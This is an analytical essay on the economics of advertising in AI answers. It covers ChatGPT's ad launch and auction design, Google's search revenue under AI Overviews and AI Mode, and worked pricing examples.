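Ads are worth running even if they cover much less than the full cost of the free tier, because OpenAI pays for the computing either way, as in Zhang and colleagues' model. Free users can also become subscribers. If one in a hundred subscribes to Plus each year, that adds $2.40 per free user in the first year, about as much as ads add at their holiday peak.

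But a good free tier can also tempt subscribers to stop paying. When someone drops from Go to the free plan, OpenAI loses $96 a year and needs the ad revenue from nearly 40 average users to replace it, even at the holiday rate. OpenAI took this risk in August 2026 when, according to CloudZero, it removed the limit on text messages for free accounts, which had been about ten every five hours. Go subscribers now pay mainly for extra file uploads, more images and a longer memory, and they also see ads.

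### Altman's change of mind

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had long opposed ads. In 2024 he called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and said he hated ads as an aesthetic choice, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. He also called ads a "last resort". The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* recalls his warning that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy or where to go on holiday. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, treats the later launch as the betrayal of a promise. That is a little unfair, since companies do turn to a last resort when other sources of money fall short. But OpenAI's subscriptions and business sales were growing fast when it launched ads, so it still had other options.

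In November 2025 Altman was still criticising Google's advertising model. "Ads on a Google search are dependent on Google doing badly," he said, which is close to Brin and Page's argument about the airline. By then OpenAI was preparing to sell ads. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, who had overseen the advertising product at the grocery delivery company Instacart, was interviewing candidates to lead an ads team, and reports that month described internal mock-ups of ads in ChatGPT.

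On 2 December 2025 Altman issued a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT itself. He postponed advertising, which he had evidently already accepted, along with AI agents for health and shopping and a personal assistant called Pulse. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, and Sevilla and colleagues think Google's new model had arguably overtaken the one behind ChatGPT. Google was short of revenue when it declared its code yellow in 2019, and the pressure fell on the people who ran search. OpenAI's emergency came instead from a strong rival, and it delayed the ads.

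On 16 January 2026, about six weeks after the code red, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States for adults on the free and Go plans. It promised the ads would not influence the answers. On the same day it launched the Go plan, first sold in other countries, in the United States at $8 a month. The first ads appeared on 9 February.

### Wider access or more money

OpenAI said it turned to ads so that more people could use ChatGPT with fewer limits and without paying, and to help keep "free and affordable price points". It repeated the argument in August, saying that the ad-supported free tier helps keep ChatGPT available to its billion weekly users.

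OpenAI removed the message limit that month, which is the best evidence for its stated reason, because free users did get more once the ads had arrived. But a company that cared only about revenue might have done the same, since every extra message is another chance to show an ad. The two motives would lead to different treatment of users whom advertisers don't much want, such as people in countries where ad prices are low, or a student who sends fifty messages a day about chemistry and never shops. If OpenAI still serves them as generously as everybody else after several years of advertising, its stated reason will look much stronger.

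The financial motive is easier to establish. In December 2025, OpenAI projected that it would need about $200 billion in annual revenue to make a profit in 2030. The Decoder also points to its valuation, then about $500 billion, which only very fast growth could justify. Investors have since raised the valuation to $852 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares on the stock market, then postponed the sale. It cited public worry about the risks of AI, though some investors told the Financial Times that the company was also unsure how the market would value a business with such large losses.

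Ads alone cannot cover those losses. At $3 billion a year, they make up about 6% of OpenAI's current revenue and would cover less than a month of its recent operating losses. Even $15 a year from each of a billion free users would come to $15 billion, around 4% of the revenue it hopes for in 2030. But ads can show investors that an enormous free audience has some commercial value, and this may matter more than the first few billion dollars to a company that needs to keep raising money.

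OpenAI had other ways to raise money, such as working harder to sell subscriptions. If another 1% of its billion weekly users took the Go plan, OpenAI would earn $960 million a year, about as much as its entire ad business was making in August. But it is hard to get more users to pay. The share on paid plans has stayed at around one in twenty since early 2025.

Sales to businesses look like the most promising alternative to advertising, and already bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic, which keeps Claude free of ads, came close to breaking even between July and September 2026, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. The two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable, Dina notes. When a cloud partner sells Claude, Anthropic adds the sale to its revenue, but for some sales of this kind OpenAI records just the part it receives. Anthropic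 also has no free audience on the scale of ChatGPT's to pay for, so its results are better evidence for selling to companies than for giving a billion people answers without ads. Business customers also bargain hard, and OpenAI has cut its prices sharply to compete with Anthropic and with cheap models that anyone can download.

OpenAI could also take a commission on what people buy. In September 2025 it began letting users order from sellers such as Etsy and Walmart without leaving ChatGPT. A 3% commission on a $200 dehumidifier would earn it $6, more than three times the $1.72 that Rijo's advertiser paid for a click. But it would earn nothing from the many people who ask about dehumidifiers and then buy one elsewhere, and it would have a direct interest in which machine the answer recommended. OpenAI's August 2026 list of the parts of its business included subscriptions, business products,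 paid access for developers and advertising, but not shopping.

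## What AI answers do to Google's search revenue

Google, unlike OpenAI, already had an advertising business that free answers could damage. Most of its search income came from people clicking on paid links, and an AI answer gives them a reason to stay on Google's page. Someone with a damp cellar, for example, may read that airing it in summer lets humid air in, shut the window, and never click on an ad for a dehumidifier.

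AI Mode threatens Google's ads more than AI Overviews do, because it replaces the whole results page, while the usual ads can still appear above or below an AI Overview. Advertisers have known how to buy the space above the results for two decades, but a written conversation has no established place for ads. Google has to work out where to put them, how many ads people will tolerate and what they are worth.

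### Clicks on pages with an AI Overview

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published the best-known figures in July 2025. It tracked 900 American adults' browsing for a month and collected 68,879 different searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same figures and adds that people very rarely clicked on the sources cited inside the summary. People were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing a summary.

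These figures don't establish that the summaries caused the difference, because Google decides which searches get one. If it mostly writes summaries for questions that a few sentences can answer, people might have clicked less on those pages anyway. The researchers also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April 2025, after people had made their searches, so some pages may have gained or lost a summary in between. Putting pages in the wrong group this way makes the difference look smaller than it was.

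An experiment in early 2026 dealt with both problems. Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University recruited over 1,000 people to install a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. As they explain in Mobile Dev Memo's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, the extension also hid AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from AI Overviews or from chance.

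In ProMarket, an online magazine from the University of Chicago, Agarwal and Sen report that an AI Overview cut clicks on organic results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 34.5%. Pew's panel showed a 47% drop, from 15% to 8%. The two studies measured slightly different things a year apart, but their similar results suggest that the summaries caused most of the difference Pew saw. According to PPC Land, the people who had the summaries did not have a better search experience.

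The most important result for Google's revenue is that clicks on sponsored links did not change. A simple explanation is that many unpaid links lead to pages that answer a question, and the AI Overview replaces them by answering the same question. Paid links usually lead to a shop or a service, and someone who has decided to buy a dehumidifier still needs to go to a seller after reading a summary about tank sizes.

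A study of this size could miss a small decline in ad clicks, though, because people click on ads much less often than on ordinary links. Chrome extensions also ordinarily run on computers and not on phones, where a long summary pushes everything else further down the smaller screen. Two weeks is a short time too, since Google's researchers found in 2015 that people take months to learn to ignore ads. They may take as long to learn that they no longer need to scroll.

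The experiment also dealt mainly with AI Overviews. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, an entry in a public register of planned experiments that appears to describe this one, lists another group who would get an AI Mode interface for every Google search. That group's ad clicks would be directly relevant to Google's present difficulty, because the ordinary results page keeps paid links in view.

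So far, publishers have borne most of the loss. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) finds that AI Overviews reduced traffic to Wikipedia, which gets 70% to 80% of its visits from search engines. Its estimate probably understates the effect of seeing a summary, because it also covers searches that never showed one. Another study found that engagement on Reddit went up, perhaps because the summaries often cite and link to Reddit.

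In the first four months of 2026, as many as 68% of American Google searches ended without a click to a website, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro cited in UCLA Anderson Review. Business Insider, a news site, lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff. But Google launched AI Overviews only in 2024, so something else must have started that decline.

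### What Google told investors

Throughout 2025, investors asked whether AI Overviews would reduce search revenue. Google replied that the summaries earned money at about the same rate as ordinary results, a position it still held in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). The experiment makes this believable, since ads on a page with an AI Overview seem to get as many clicks as before. But Google never published the figures behind the claim. It also chooses which searches show the summaries, so it could leave them off the searches where they would harm ads the most.

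By July 2026, Google was showing AI Overviews on more commercial queries. Philipp Schindler, its chief business officer, described their monetisation as "encouraging", according to PPC Land. That is vaguer than "about the same", and could describe a rate somewhat below the old one.

On 28 October 2026, however, when Alphabet announced its results for July to September, Schindler said that growth in AI Mode searches had weighed on search revenue because of the "lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode". Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, points out that people had previously argued about this using panels and samples, many of them from companies with something to sell, whereas now a Google executive was naming AI Mode as a cause of a change in Google's own revenue. Forrester discloses that he runs a company that measures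 how visible brands are in AI answers, but this point doesn't depend on his commercial interest.

### The slowdown in 2026

Google's search revenue grew 17% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). It grew 19%, 17% and 12% in the first three quarters of 2026. Third-quarter search revenue was $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), almost the same as the $63.3 billion of the quarter before and about $1.6 billion less than analysts had expected. In the same announcement, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in the past five years.

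Schindler gave four reasons for the slowdown between the second and third quarters. The first was currency movements. The second was that some retailers in Asia and the Pacific had cut their spending after the European Union ended a customs exemption for low-value imports. The third was that media and entertainment companies had spent heavily around the football World Cup in the second quarter and then returned to normal. The fourth was AI Mode. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, added that search growth had begun to speed up in the third quarter of 2025, which made the year-on-year comparison harder.

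Forrester checked the currency explanation against Alphabet's accounts. Currency movements added about a point to company-wide growth in the second quarter and slightly reduced it in the third. Alphabet doesn't publish a separate figure for search, but unless currency affects search much more than the rest of the company, it explains only one or two of the five points. If AI Mode reduced growth by less than currency did, as Schindler's ranking implies, it took away two points at most. Two points of growth on the previous year's $56.6 billion is about $1.1 billion for the quarter.

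The number of clicks on ads suggests some caution about that ranking. Paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter and, according to Rijo, 11% over the first nine months of the year, so they must have risen 12% or 13% in the first half. The average price of a click rose 4% in both the third quarter and the nine months. Currency movements change the dollar value of a click abroad but not how often people click. A slowdown caused mainly by currency should therefore show up in the price, but most of this one shows up in the number of clicks. Rounding or a rise in local prices could hide a point or two of currency effect, but the other causes together seem to have mattered more. A page with fewer ads would be an obvious reason for fewer clicks, though Alphabet has not published enough to separate the effect of AI Mode from those of the World Cup and the Asian retailers.

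Forrester mainly argues that every cause except AI Mode is temporary. Currency swings reverse, the World Cup is over, advertisers will adjust to the customs rules, and a comparison with an unusually strong period affects growth for only about a year. AI Mode is the only cause that grows every quarter, because Google is promoting it. He is right that it is the one to watch, though new temporary causes tend to replace old ones, and Google has an incentive to cite them.

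### The fall in the share price

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% to $283.82 on 29 October, the day after the results, cutting its market value by about $482 billion. It was their worst day since the company listed in 2004 (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*). Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) attributed the fall to weak ad sales and revenue below expectations, which had left investors worried about AI. Fortune's *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) notes that four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose that day, so the fall was not part of a wider market decline.

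Search was only part of the bad news. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $9.07 billion, when analysts had expected about minus $2.7 billion. Capital spending is still rising as Google builds data centres, and according to Rijo, the company has promised to buy a further $924.4 billion of chips, electricity and other things over the coming years. An investor could have sold the shares because of this spending, whatever they thought of AI Mode.

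Profit also looked bad, for a reason unrelated to search. Earnings were $2.12 a share, against the $3.01 or so that analysts expected, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). Alphabet had a net loss of $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in other companies, or about 70 cents a share before tax, after gaining $10.73 billion on them a year earlier. Operating profit, which excludes these gains and losses, rose 30%.

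The size of the fall suggests that investors were thinking about later years. A shortfall of $1.6 billion a quarter is $6.4 billion a year, and the loss in market value was 75 times as large. One weak quarter does not usually reduce a company's value by that much. Some investors must have changed their minds about how quickly search would grow or how much the data centres would ever earn, but a single day's share price can't show how many held each view.

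Landymore (2026), in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, takes the gloomiest view. He writes that fewer people see and click on Google's ads because AI Overviews give them the answer first, but Alphabet's filing shows that ad clicks rose by 8%. He also cites a New York Times report that search brought in less than half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. This is true, but search's share fell from about 55% a year earlier mainly because revenue from Google Cloud, which rents out computing, doubled to $30.71 billion.

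His example of an individual advertiser is more troubling for Google. Marshall Evans, who buys search ads for small businesses, used to spend $2,000 a month for one client and now spends $500. He moved the rest to Reddit and streaming services because AI takes up so much of the results page. One client proves little about millions of advertisers, but total clicks can keep rising while small firms leave if larger ones buy more, and the totals would not show the loss until many had gone.

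### Revenue per search

Google doesn't publish quarterly search counts, so its revenue per search has to be estimated. In March 2025 it said that people made more than five trillion searches a year. Search revenue of $63.35 billion a quarter is about $253 billion a year, which at five trillion searches is about 5 cents each, or $50 per thousand. This is an upper limit, because the number of searches has grown since then and some of the revenue comes from ads outside search. If Google now handles six trillion searches a year, it earns about 4.2 cents on each.

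The imaginary answer engine in the opening section earned half a cent per answer, at prices like those on ChatGPT. Even at 4 cents, the average Google search brings in eight times as much, and that average includes searches that carry no ads.

The change in revenue per search depends on how fast searches grew, and Google said only that the growth was the best in five years. Revenue rose 12%, so revenue per search fell if searches grew faster than that. If searches rose 15%, for example, revenue per search fell 2.6% from a year earlier, despite the higher price of a click.

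A made-up example shows how AI Mode can produce this result while every part of the business is growing. Suppose that an ordinary search earns 4 cents and an AI Mode search earns 2, that the total number of searches rises by 15%, and that AI Mode's share of them goes from 2% to 10%:

| | Searches a year ago | Searches now | Revenue a year ago | Revenue now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search (4 cents) | 980 | 1,035 | $39.20 | $41.40 |
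| AI Mode (2 cents) | 20 | 115 | $0.40 | $2.30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,150 | $39.60 | $43.70 |

Searches grow by 15% but revenue grows by only 10.4%. Nobody has cut a price or removed an ad, and both kinds of search bring in more than they did. The growth rate falls because more of the searches happen on the page that earns less. In general, if searches grow by g, AI Mode's share rises from s₀ to s₁, and an AI Mode search earns a fraction d less than an ordinary one, then

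revenue growth = (1 + g) × (1 − d × s₁) ÷ (1 − d × s₀) − 1

In the example, g is 0.15, d is 0.5, and the shares are 0.02 and 0.10. Any increase in the price of a click is additional.

The slowdown lasts only as long as AI Mode's share keeps rising. If the share stayed at 10% the next year, revenue would again grow by 15%, although from a lower base than it would otherwise have had. If it rose to 18%, revenue would grow by about 10% for a second year. If every search moved to AI Mode and went on earning half as much, Google would need twice as many searches to earn what it did before, which would take five years at 15% growth a year.

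The table doesn't show whether the extra 95 AI Mode searches replaced ordinary searches, and the accounts would look the same in either case. If they did, AI Mode has cost Google $1.90, because each ordinary search would have earned 2 cents more. If people would not have made these searches without AI Mode, it has brought in an extra $1.90, and revenue would have grown by less than 6% without it.

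Google prefers the second reading, and Pichai credits its investment in AI with the growth in searches. The experiment by Agarwal and Sen gives this little support, since people who saw AI Overviews searched no more often than people who did not. It tested AI Overviews for two weeks, and AI Mode may well be different because it invites follow-up questions. But Forrester questions what now counts as a query. If Google counts each follow-up as a search, shopping for a dehumidifier may now count as three searches instead of one. Query growth would then be high, and revenue per query low, even if people wanted no more from Google than before.

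Some AI Mode searches would otherwise have gone to a rival. UCLA Anderson Review describes research finding that people who take up chatbots search the web less. Google earns nothing from a question asked on ChatGPT, so for these people its choice is between 2 cents from AI Mode and nothing. This is the strongest argument for promoting AI Mode despite its lower revenue, and it would hold even if AI Mode never earned as much as ordinary search.

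### Whether the gap is temporary

Google describes AI Mode's lower earnings as temporary. AI Overviews also worried investors at first, and Google says they went on to earn about as much as ordinary results. Closing the gap would make a large difference to revenue. In the example above, if an AI Mode search earned 3 cents the next year instead of 2, revenue would grow by nearly 16% even as AI Mode's share rose to 18%.

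But AI Overviews are a weak precedent for AI Mode. Google added them to a results page that was already profitable, and the experiment suggests that the existing ads kept working, so Google did not need to find a new way to make money from the summaries. In AI Mode that page is gone, and new kinds of ad have to earn what the old ones did. In slides from April 2019, Google warned that new ad formats rarely earn as much as search ads.

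Part of the revenue gap is probably temporary. AI Mode's longer queries give advertisers more information, and its ads are recent, so Google has had little time to adjust them. Any new ad space also earns less at first, because few advertisers bid for it and nobody knows what it is worth. But the part of the gap that comes from people finishing their search without needing a shop's website may last, and better answers would make it larger.

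The effect on Google's search revenue will depend on whether revenue per AI Mode search rises faster than AI Mode's share of searches. Google has published neither figure. Schindler's statement indicates only that AI Mode earns less per search than ordinary search, not whether it earns 90% as much or 20%. Until Google gives a figure, the best substitute is to compare the growth of search revenue with the growth of searches, and that comparison worsened in the third quarter.

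Google could also slow the change by making AI Mode harder to find, but there is little evidence that it is doing so. On 30 October, a user, Len Raleigh, posted that the AI Mode button had vanished from the search bar in one of his Chrome sessions, and some news sites reported that Google was testing its removal. Rijo found only that post behind the reports, and Search Engine Roundtable could not reproduce the change. Such a test is conceivable, given what Google's ads executives asked of the Chrome team in 2019. But Google often tests button changes on small groups of users, and in the same week it extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries.

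## How an ad is matched to a conversation and priced

On an ordinary results page, Google can show ads that advertisers bought by keyword. OpenAI had no such page, so it had to build a way to choose an ad for a conversation that might cover several subjects over thirty messages. OpenAI described the system in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains it step by step.

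The system that picks the ad runs alongside the one that writes the reply and has its own services, models and code. If the ad system is slow or fails, the reply still arrives on time, without an ad. The ad system uses the conversation to choose an ad, and OpenAI promises that ads don't influence the replies.

### From the conversation to a shortlist

Suppose the person with the damp cellar has told ChatGPT the room's size, their budget and that a baby is asleep upstairs. The ad system turns this conversation into search queries, perhaps "quiet dehumidifier small basement", and into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts on similar subjects have similar lists.

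Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The conversation's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), and the ads' embeddings are (0.6, 0.8) for a dehumidifier, (1, 0) for damp-proof paint and (−0.6, 0.8) for running shoes. A common measure of closeness multiplies two embeddings position by position and adds the products. The dehumidifier scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, the paint 0.8 and the shoes zero. A system of this kind would shortlist the dehumidifier and the paint.

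OpenAI announced in October that more than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns on ChatGPT, so comparing a conversation with every ad would take too long. The system uses approximate-neighbour indexes, which organise the ads in advance so that a search checks only the likeliest ones. The search sometimes misses a good ad, but it finishes before the user has read the reply.

A language model that OpenAI has trained further for this task also reads the conversation and nominates ads, separately from the index search. This probably helps with details that closeness in meaning misses. For example, an ad for a drainage pump is close in meaning to any conversation about a wet cellar, but a user who has mentioned a landlord is unlikely to install one.

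The system then checks the candidates for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting choices and OpenAI's policies, remove duplicates and manage budgets. Managing a budget includes pacing, which means spreading the spending over time. A shop with a daily budget of $240 might spend about $10 an hour so that its ads are still running in the evening.

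The surviving ads go to an auction, which determines placement and price. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets intent over several turns and runs the auctions. EconoTimes reports more precisely that the model proposes and an auction tool decides who wins and what they pay. This matters to advertisers because a language model, unlike a formula, might give different prices for the same bids.

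The winning ad may still not appear, because a last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late to display. For example, a cheerful dehumidifier ad might match a person's earlier messages but would be a mistake if their latest message reveals that mould in the cellar has put a child in hospital. OpenAI is also preparing trials with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, two firms that check where ads appear, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The trials concern whether the surrounding conversation suits a brand, so they will not test whether the answers are independent of the ads.

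The user sees a card below the reply with the advertiser's name, logo, headline, description and picture. A different model writes a neutral introduction to it. Since October, OpenAI has also been able to alter parts of the ad to make it more relevant. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) lists rewriting headlines, resizing images, translating text and changing which page the ad leads to. MediaPost expects this to unnerve some advertisers, and companies that sell insurance or medicines have good reason to worry about headlines their lawyers haven't reviewed.

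### Context hints

An advertiser on ChatGPT writes a context hint, a short description of the conversations in which its product might be useful, whereas a Google advertiser can buy a keyword such as "dehumidifier". *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers, gives the limit for a hint as 280 characters. A maker of dehumidifiers might write, "People with damp basements, condensation or mould who are comparing ways to dry a small room." The hint covers a group of ads, and the system uses it along with each ad's title, text and landing page, the page that opens when someone clicks.

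OpenAI warns that hints are not exact-match keywords and do not guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation. Advertisers that qualify can also list "negative phrases" to keep their ads away from certain subjects, but OpenAI offers this only for narrow needs.

Hints save advertisers from guessing every way a person might describe a wet cellar, but they also give advertisers less control. Google shows advertisers many of the searches that triggered their ads and lets them exclude the useless ones. ChatGPT advertisers receive totals for impressions, clicks, spending and conversions, and Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* points out that every decision about where an ad appears goes through OpenAI's own system. An advertiser whose clicks are not turning into sales can rewrite the hint and see whether the totals improve, but it can't read the conversations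 to find out what went wrong. Those conversations are private, so OpenAI could hardly offer more detail without breaking a promise to its users.

Advertisers can still infer a little about a user's conversation. OpenAI lets them attach fixed tracking codes to a link, and the codes remain when someone clicks it. If a shop runs one group of ads with the hint "people whose homes have flooded", it can identify the visitors who came from that group and guess what they had been discussing. The guess may be wrong, since hints only guide the matching, but visitors probably don't know that the shop can make it.

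### Past chats and customer lists

With personalisation switched on, the system can also draw on a person's wider use of ChatGPT. At launch, OpenAI said it matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads (quoted in Battelle, 2026, *First Look at OpenAI Ads*). Someone who mentioned damp in passing while asking about buying a house in March might therefore see an ad for a dehumidifier in June. Users can turn personalisation off, and what the system may use also depends on the country.

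Battelle, who has long written about the search industry, was unimpressed by the promise that advertisers never see the chats. He described the policy as leasing people's data in aggregate instead of selling it. That fairly describes how Google and Facebook work too, although people tend to tell a chatbot more than they type into a search box.

Since July 2026, advertisers have been able to upload customer lists, which OpenAI calls custom audiences, and bid more or less to reach the people on them. A shop can, for example, exclude everyone who bought a dehumidifier last year. It can also install a pixel, a piece of code on its website that reports purchases to OpenAI. The ad system uses these reports to identify which kinds of conversation lead to sales.

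Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* argues that chatbots have an advantage over older media in matching ads to people. Search ads depend on what somebody wants now, and social network ads on data about the person. A chatbot can use the conversation when it reveals an intention to buy and fall back on the person's history when it does not. It can also hold an ad until a need becomes clear. If someone asks how to get around Disney World without a car, a few questions about dates, children and budget may show that they need a hotel near the monorail, and the ad can appear then.

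The second half of the argument is weaker than the first. An ad matched to a person's history instead of the conversation is an ordinary display ad shown in a chatbot. Mobile Dev Memo argues that users will tolerate ads unrelated to what they are discussing if the ads interest them, and compares ChatGPT with Netflix and Spotify. But people don't describe their problems to Netflix or Spotify as they do to ChatGPT, so an ad that reflects last month's conversation may make them wonder what else ChatGPT remembers. The comparison doesn't show how many people will mind.

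### How Google matches ads to AI answers

Google uses the campaigns its advertisers already run, so most did not have to do anything to appear in AI Overviews or AI Mode. Advertisers supply keywords, product lists or a website, and Google's software matches these to searches. For an ad inside an AI Overview, Google considers both the user's query and the text of the summary.

This makes it possible to sell ads on questions that no advertiser would have bought before. Someone who searches "why does my cellar smell" hasn't said they want to buy anything, but if the AI Overview attributes the smell to damp air and mentions dehumidifiers, an ad for one now fits the page. Google's optional AI Max tool also finds suitable searches beyond the advertiser's own keywords. According to Mobile Dev Memo, Google said that 500,000 advertisers had adopted the tool and that it reached billions of additional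 searches that had been hard to sell ads against.

Matching ads to the summary makes the answer part of the sales process, which a list of links never was. A summary that mentions three kinds of product qualifies for more ads than one that only suggests opening a window. This would be true even if Google's ads team had no involvement in the summaries. It is also true of ChatGPT when an earlier reply in the conversation has mentioned something people can buy.

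Google starts with far more advertisers than OpenAI, and they have spent years working out what a click is worth to them. OpenAI's advantage is that its conversations are longer. So far Google's advantage seems to matter more, since an average Google search earns several times as much as a ChatGPT answer is likely to. But even with all those advertisers, Google earns less in AI Mode than in ordinary search.

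### The auction, worked through

OpenAI describes its auction as relevance-weighted and second-price. Advertisers state the most they would pay for a click or for a thousand impressions, and OpenAI suggests that those buying clicks start with a maximum of $3 to $5. It has not published the formula that combines bid and relevance. The simplest version, which is close to Google's from 2002, multiplies the bid by the expected click-through rate. Take three sellers of dehumidifiers:

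| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Expected click-through rate | Score (bid × rate × 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 1.0% | $50 |
| B | $3.00 | 2.5% | $75 |
| C | $4.00 | 1.2% | $48 |

B has the lowest bid and wins. It pays just enough to match A, the runner-up:

price per click = runner-up's bid × runner-up's rate ÷ winner's rate

This gives $5 × 1% ÷ 2.5%, or $2.00. A thousand impressions produce 25 clicks, so OpenAI earns $50.

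If the auction ranked ads by bid alone, A would win and pay C's bid of $4 per click. A thousand impressions would produce 10 clicks and $40. In this example, weighting by relevance earns the platform $10 more, lets B buy clicks for two thirds of what it was willing to pay, and shows users an ad they are two and a half times as likely to click.

The weighting does not always raise revenue. If A's click-through rate were 2%, A would win under either rule. Ranked by bid alone, it would pay $4 a click, or $80 per thousand impressions. If it had to beat B's score, it would pay $3.75 a click, or $75 per thousand. The gain comes from auctions in which the highest bidder has a dull or badly matched ad.

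Charging the runner-up's price also makes bidding simpler. Suppose a click is worth $3 to B. If B bids $2.50 instead, it still wins and pays $2. If it bids $1.90, its score falls to $47.50, and it loses clicks that would each have brought it $1 of profit. Any extra clicks it won by bidding above $3 would lose it money. B may as well bid what a click is worth to it, which suits a small shop with nobody to manage its bids.

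Many campaigns now aim for sales instead of clicks. An advertiser chooses an outcome, such as a purchase, and the system uses data from the pixel to predict how likely each click is to lead to one. If a sale is worth $40 and the chance is 5%, a click is worth $2, and in a conversation where the chance is 10%, it is worth $4. Advertisers usually still pay for the click. Ranking by click-through rate rewards ads that attract people by exaggerating. Predicting sales partly corrects this, because the predicted value of an ad's clicks falls if hardly any of those people buy.

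### What the unpublished weighting could change

OpenAI says its system aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users, so its formula may include more than the chance of a click. Suppose it also includes a usefulness grade between 0 and 1. A and C get 1, but B gets 0.6 because its landing page is full of pop-ups. With the same bids and click-through rates as before, B's score drops to $45 and A wins with $50. A pays $4.80 a click to match C's score, and OpenAI earns $48.

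A grade like this could protect users, since OpenAI would be giving up $2 to keep a bad page off the screen. OpenAI could also use it to raise prices. If it multiplied A's score by 1.2 and left the others unchanged, B would still win but would pay $2.40 instead of $2. This adjustment is nearly the same as the squashing that Judge Mehta described at Google. There is no evidence that OpenAI does anything like this, but advertisers have no way to check. The court order requiring Google to disclose material changes to its auctions does not cover OpenAI.

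A rival's budget can also change the price. If pacing takes A out of the auction for an hour, C becomes the runner-up and B pays $1.92. When an advertiser's price per click changes from day to day, the cause could be a change in bids, predictions, budgets or the formula itself.

### When better matching brings in less

OpenAI tells advertisers that a conversation gives richer signals than keywords do. Because of the second-price auction, it doesn't clearly follow that ChatGPT can charge more for its ads.

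Suppose the conversation helps the platform find a better moment for B's ad, and its click-through rate rises from 2.5% to 3.5%. B's score rises to $105, but A's stays at $50, so B still pays only $50 per thousand impressions. B now gets 35 clicks for that money, at $1.43 each, so it receives the whole benefit of the platform's better matching.

Now suppose the user mentions that the cellar is unheated and close to freezing in winter. Ordinary dehumidifiers work badly in the cold because their coils ice up. If only B sells a type that copes, fewer people will click on A and C, and more will click on B:

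| What happens | A's score | B's score | C's score | B pays per click | Platform earns per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 | $75 | $48 | $2.00 | $50 |
| Better match for B alone (3.5%) | $50 | $105 | $48 | $1.43 | $50 |
| Cold cellar: A 0.4%, B 4%, C 0.3% | $20 | $120 | $12 | $0.50 | $20 |
| Better match for all three (rates up by half) | $75 | $112.50 | $72 | $2.00 | $75 |

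The user sees the most useful ad in the third row. B pays $20 for 40 clicks that are worth $120 to it. The platform earns less than half of what it did when it knew less about the cellar. The platform gains from better matching only when the match also improves for the runner-up, as in the last row.

Economists studied this problem before chatbots carried ads. *Online Advertising* (Levin and Milgrom, 2009) describes "conflation", which means treating similar things as one product so that enough buyers compete for it. Grain traders do this when they sell wheat by grade rather than by field. The first row of the table shows an ad platform that treats all damp-cellar conversations as one product, and the third row shows one that separates out the cold cellars. *Selling Impressions* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2021) describes the trade-off in this choice. More information about the viewer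 improves the match and so creates more value to share, but fewer advertisers then compete for each viewer, and the winning advertiser keeps more of that value.

In Bergemann and Bonatti's model (*Targeting in Advertising Markets*, 2010), better targeting always produces more matches between consumers and products, but the price of an ad first rises and then falls as targeting improves. Advertisers pay more at first because they waste less on people who will never buy. The price later falls because fewer firms compete for each narrow group of people.

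It is hard to tell which side of the peak ChatGPT is on. Its 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns across 89 countries, and some have surely stopped. That averages about 1,100 per country, spread across all kinds of products, so outside the United States many conversations must attract only one serious bidder or none. OpenAI has some ways to limit the lost revenue. It could set a minimum price of $40 per thousand impressions, which would make B pay $1 a click in the cold cellar conversation and earn the platform $40 instead of $20. But the ad space would stay empty whenever no bid reached the minimum. Context hints may also help, perhaps by accident. Because they are loose descriptions, A and C can't easily use them to stay out of conversations about cold cellars, so both remain in the auction unless the system's own predictions push them down.

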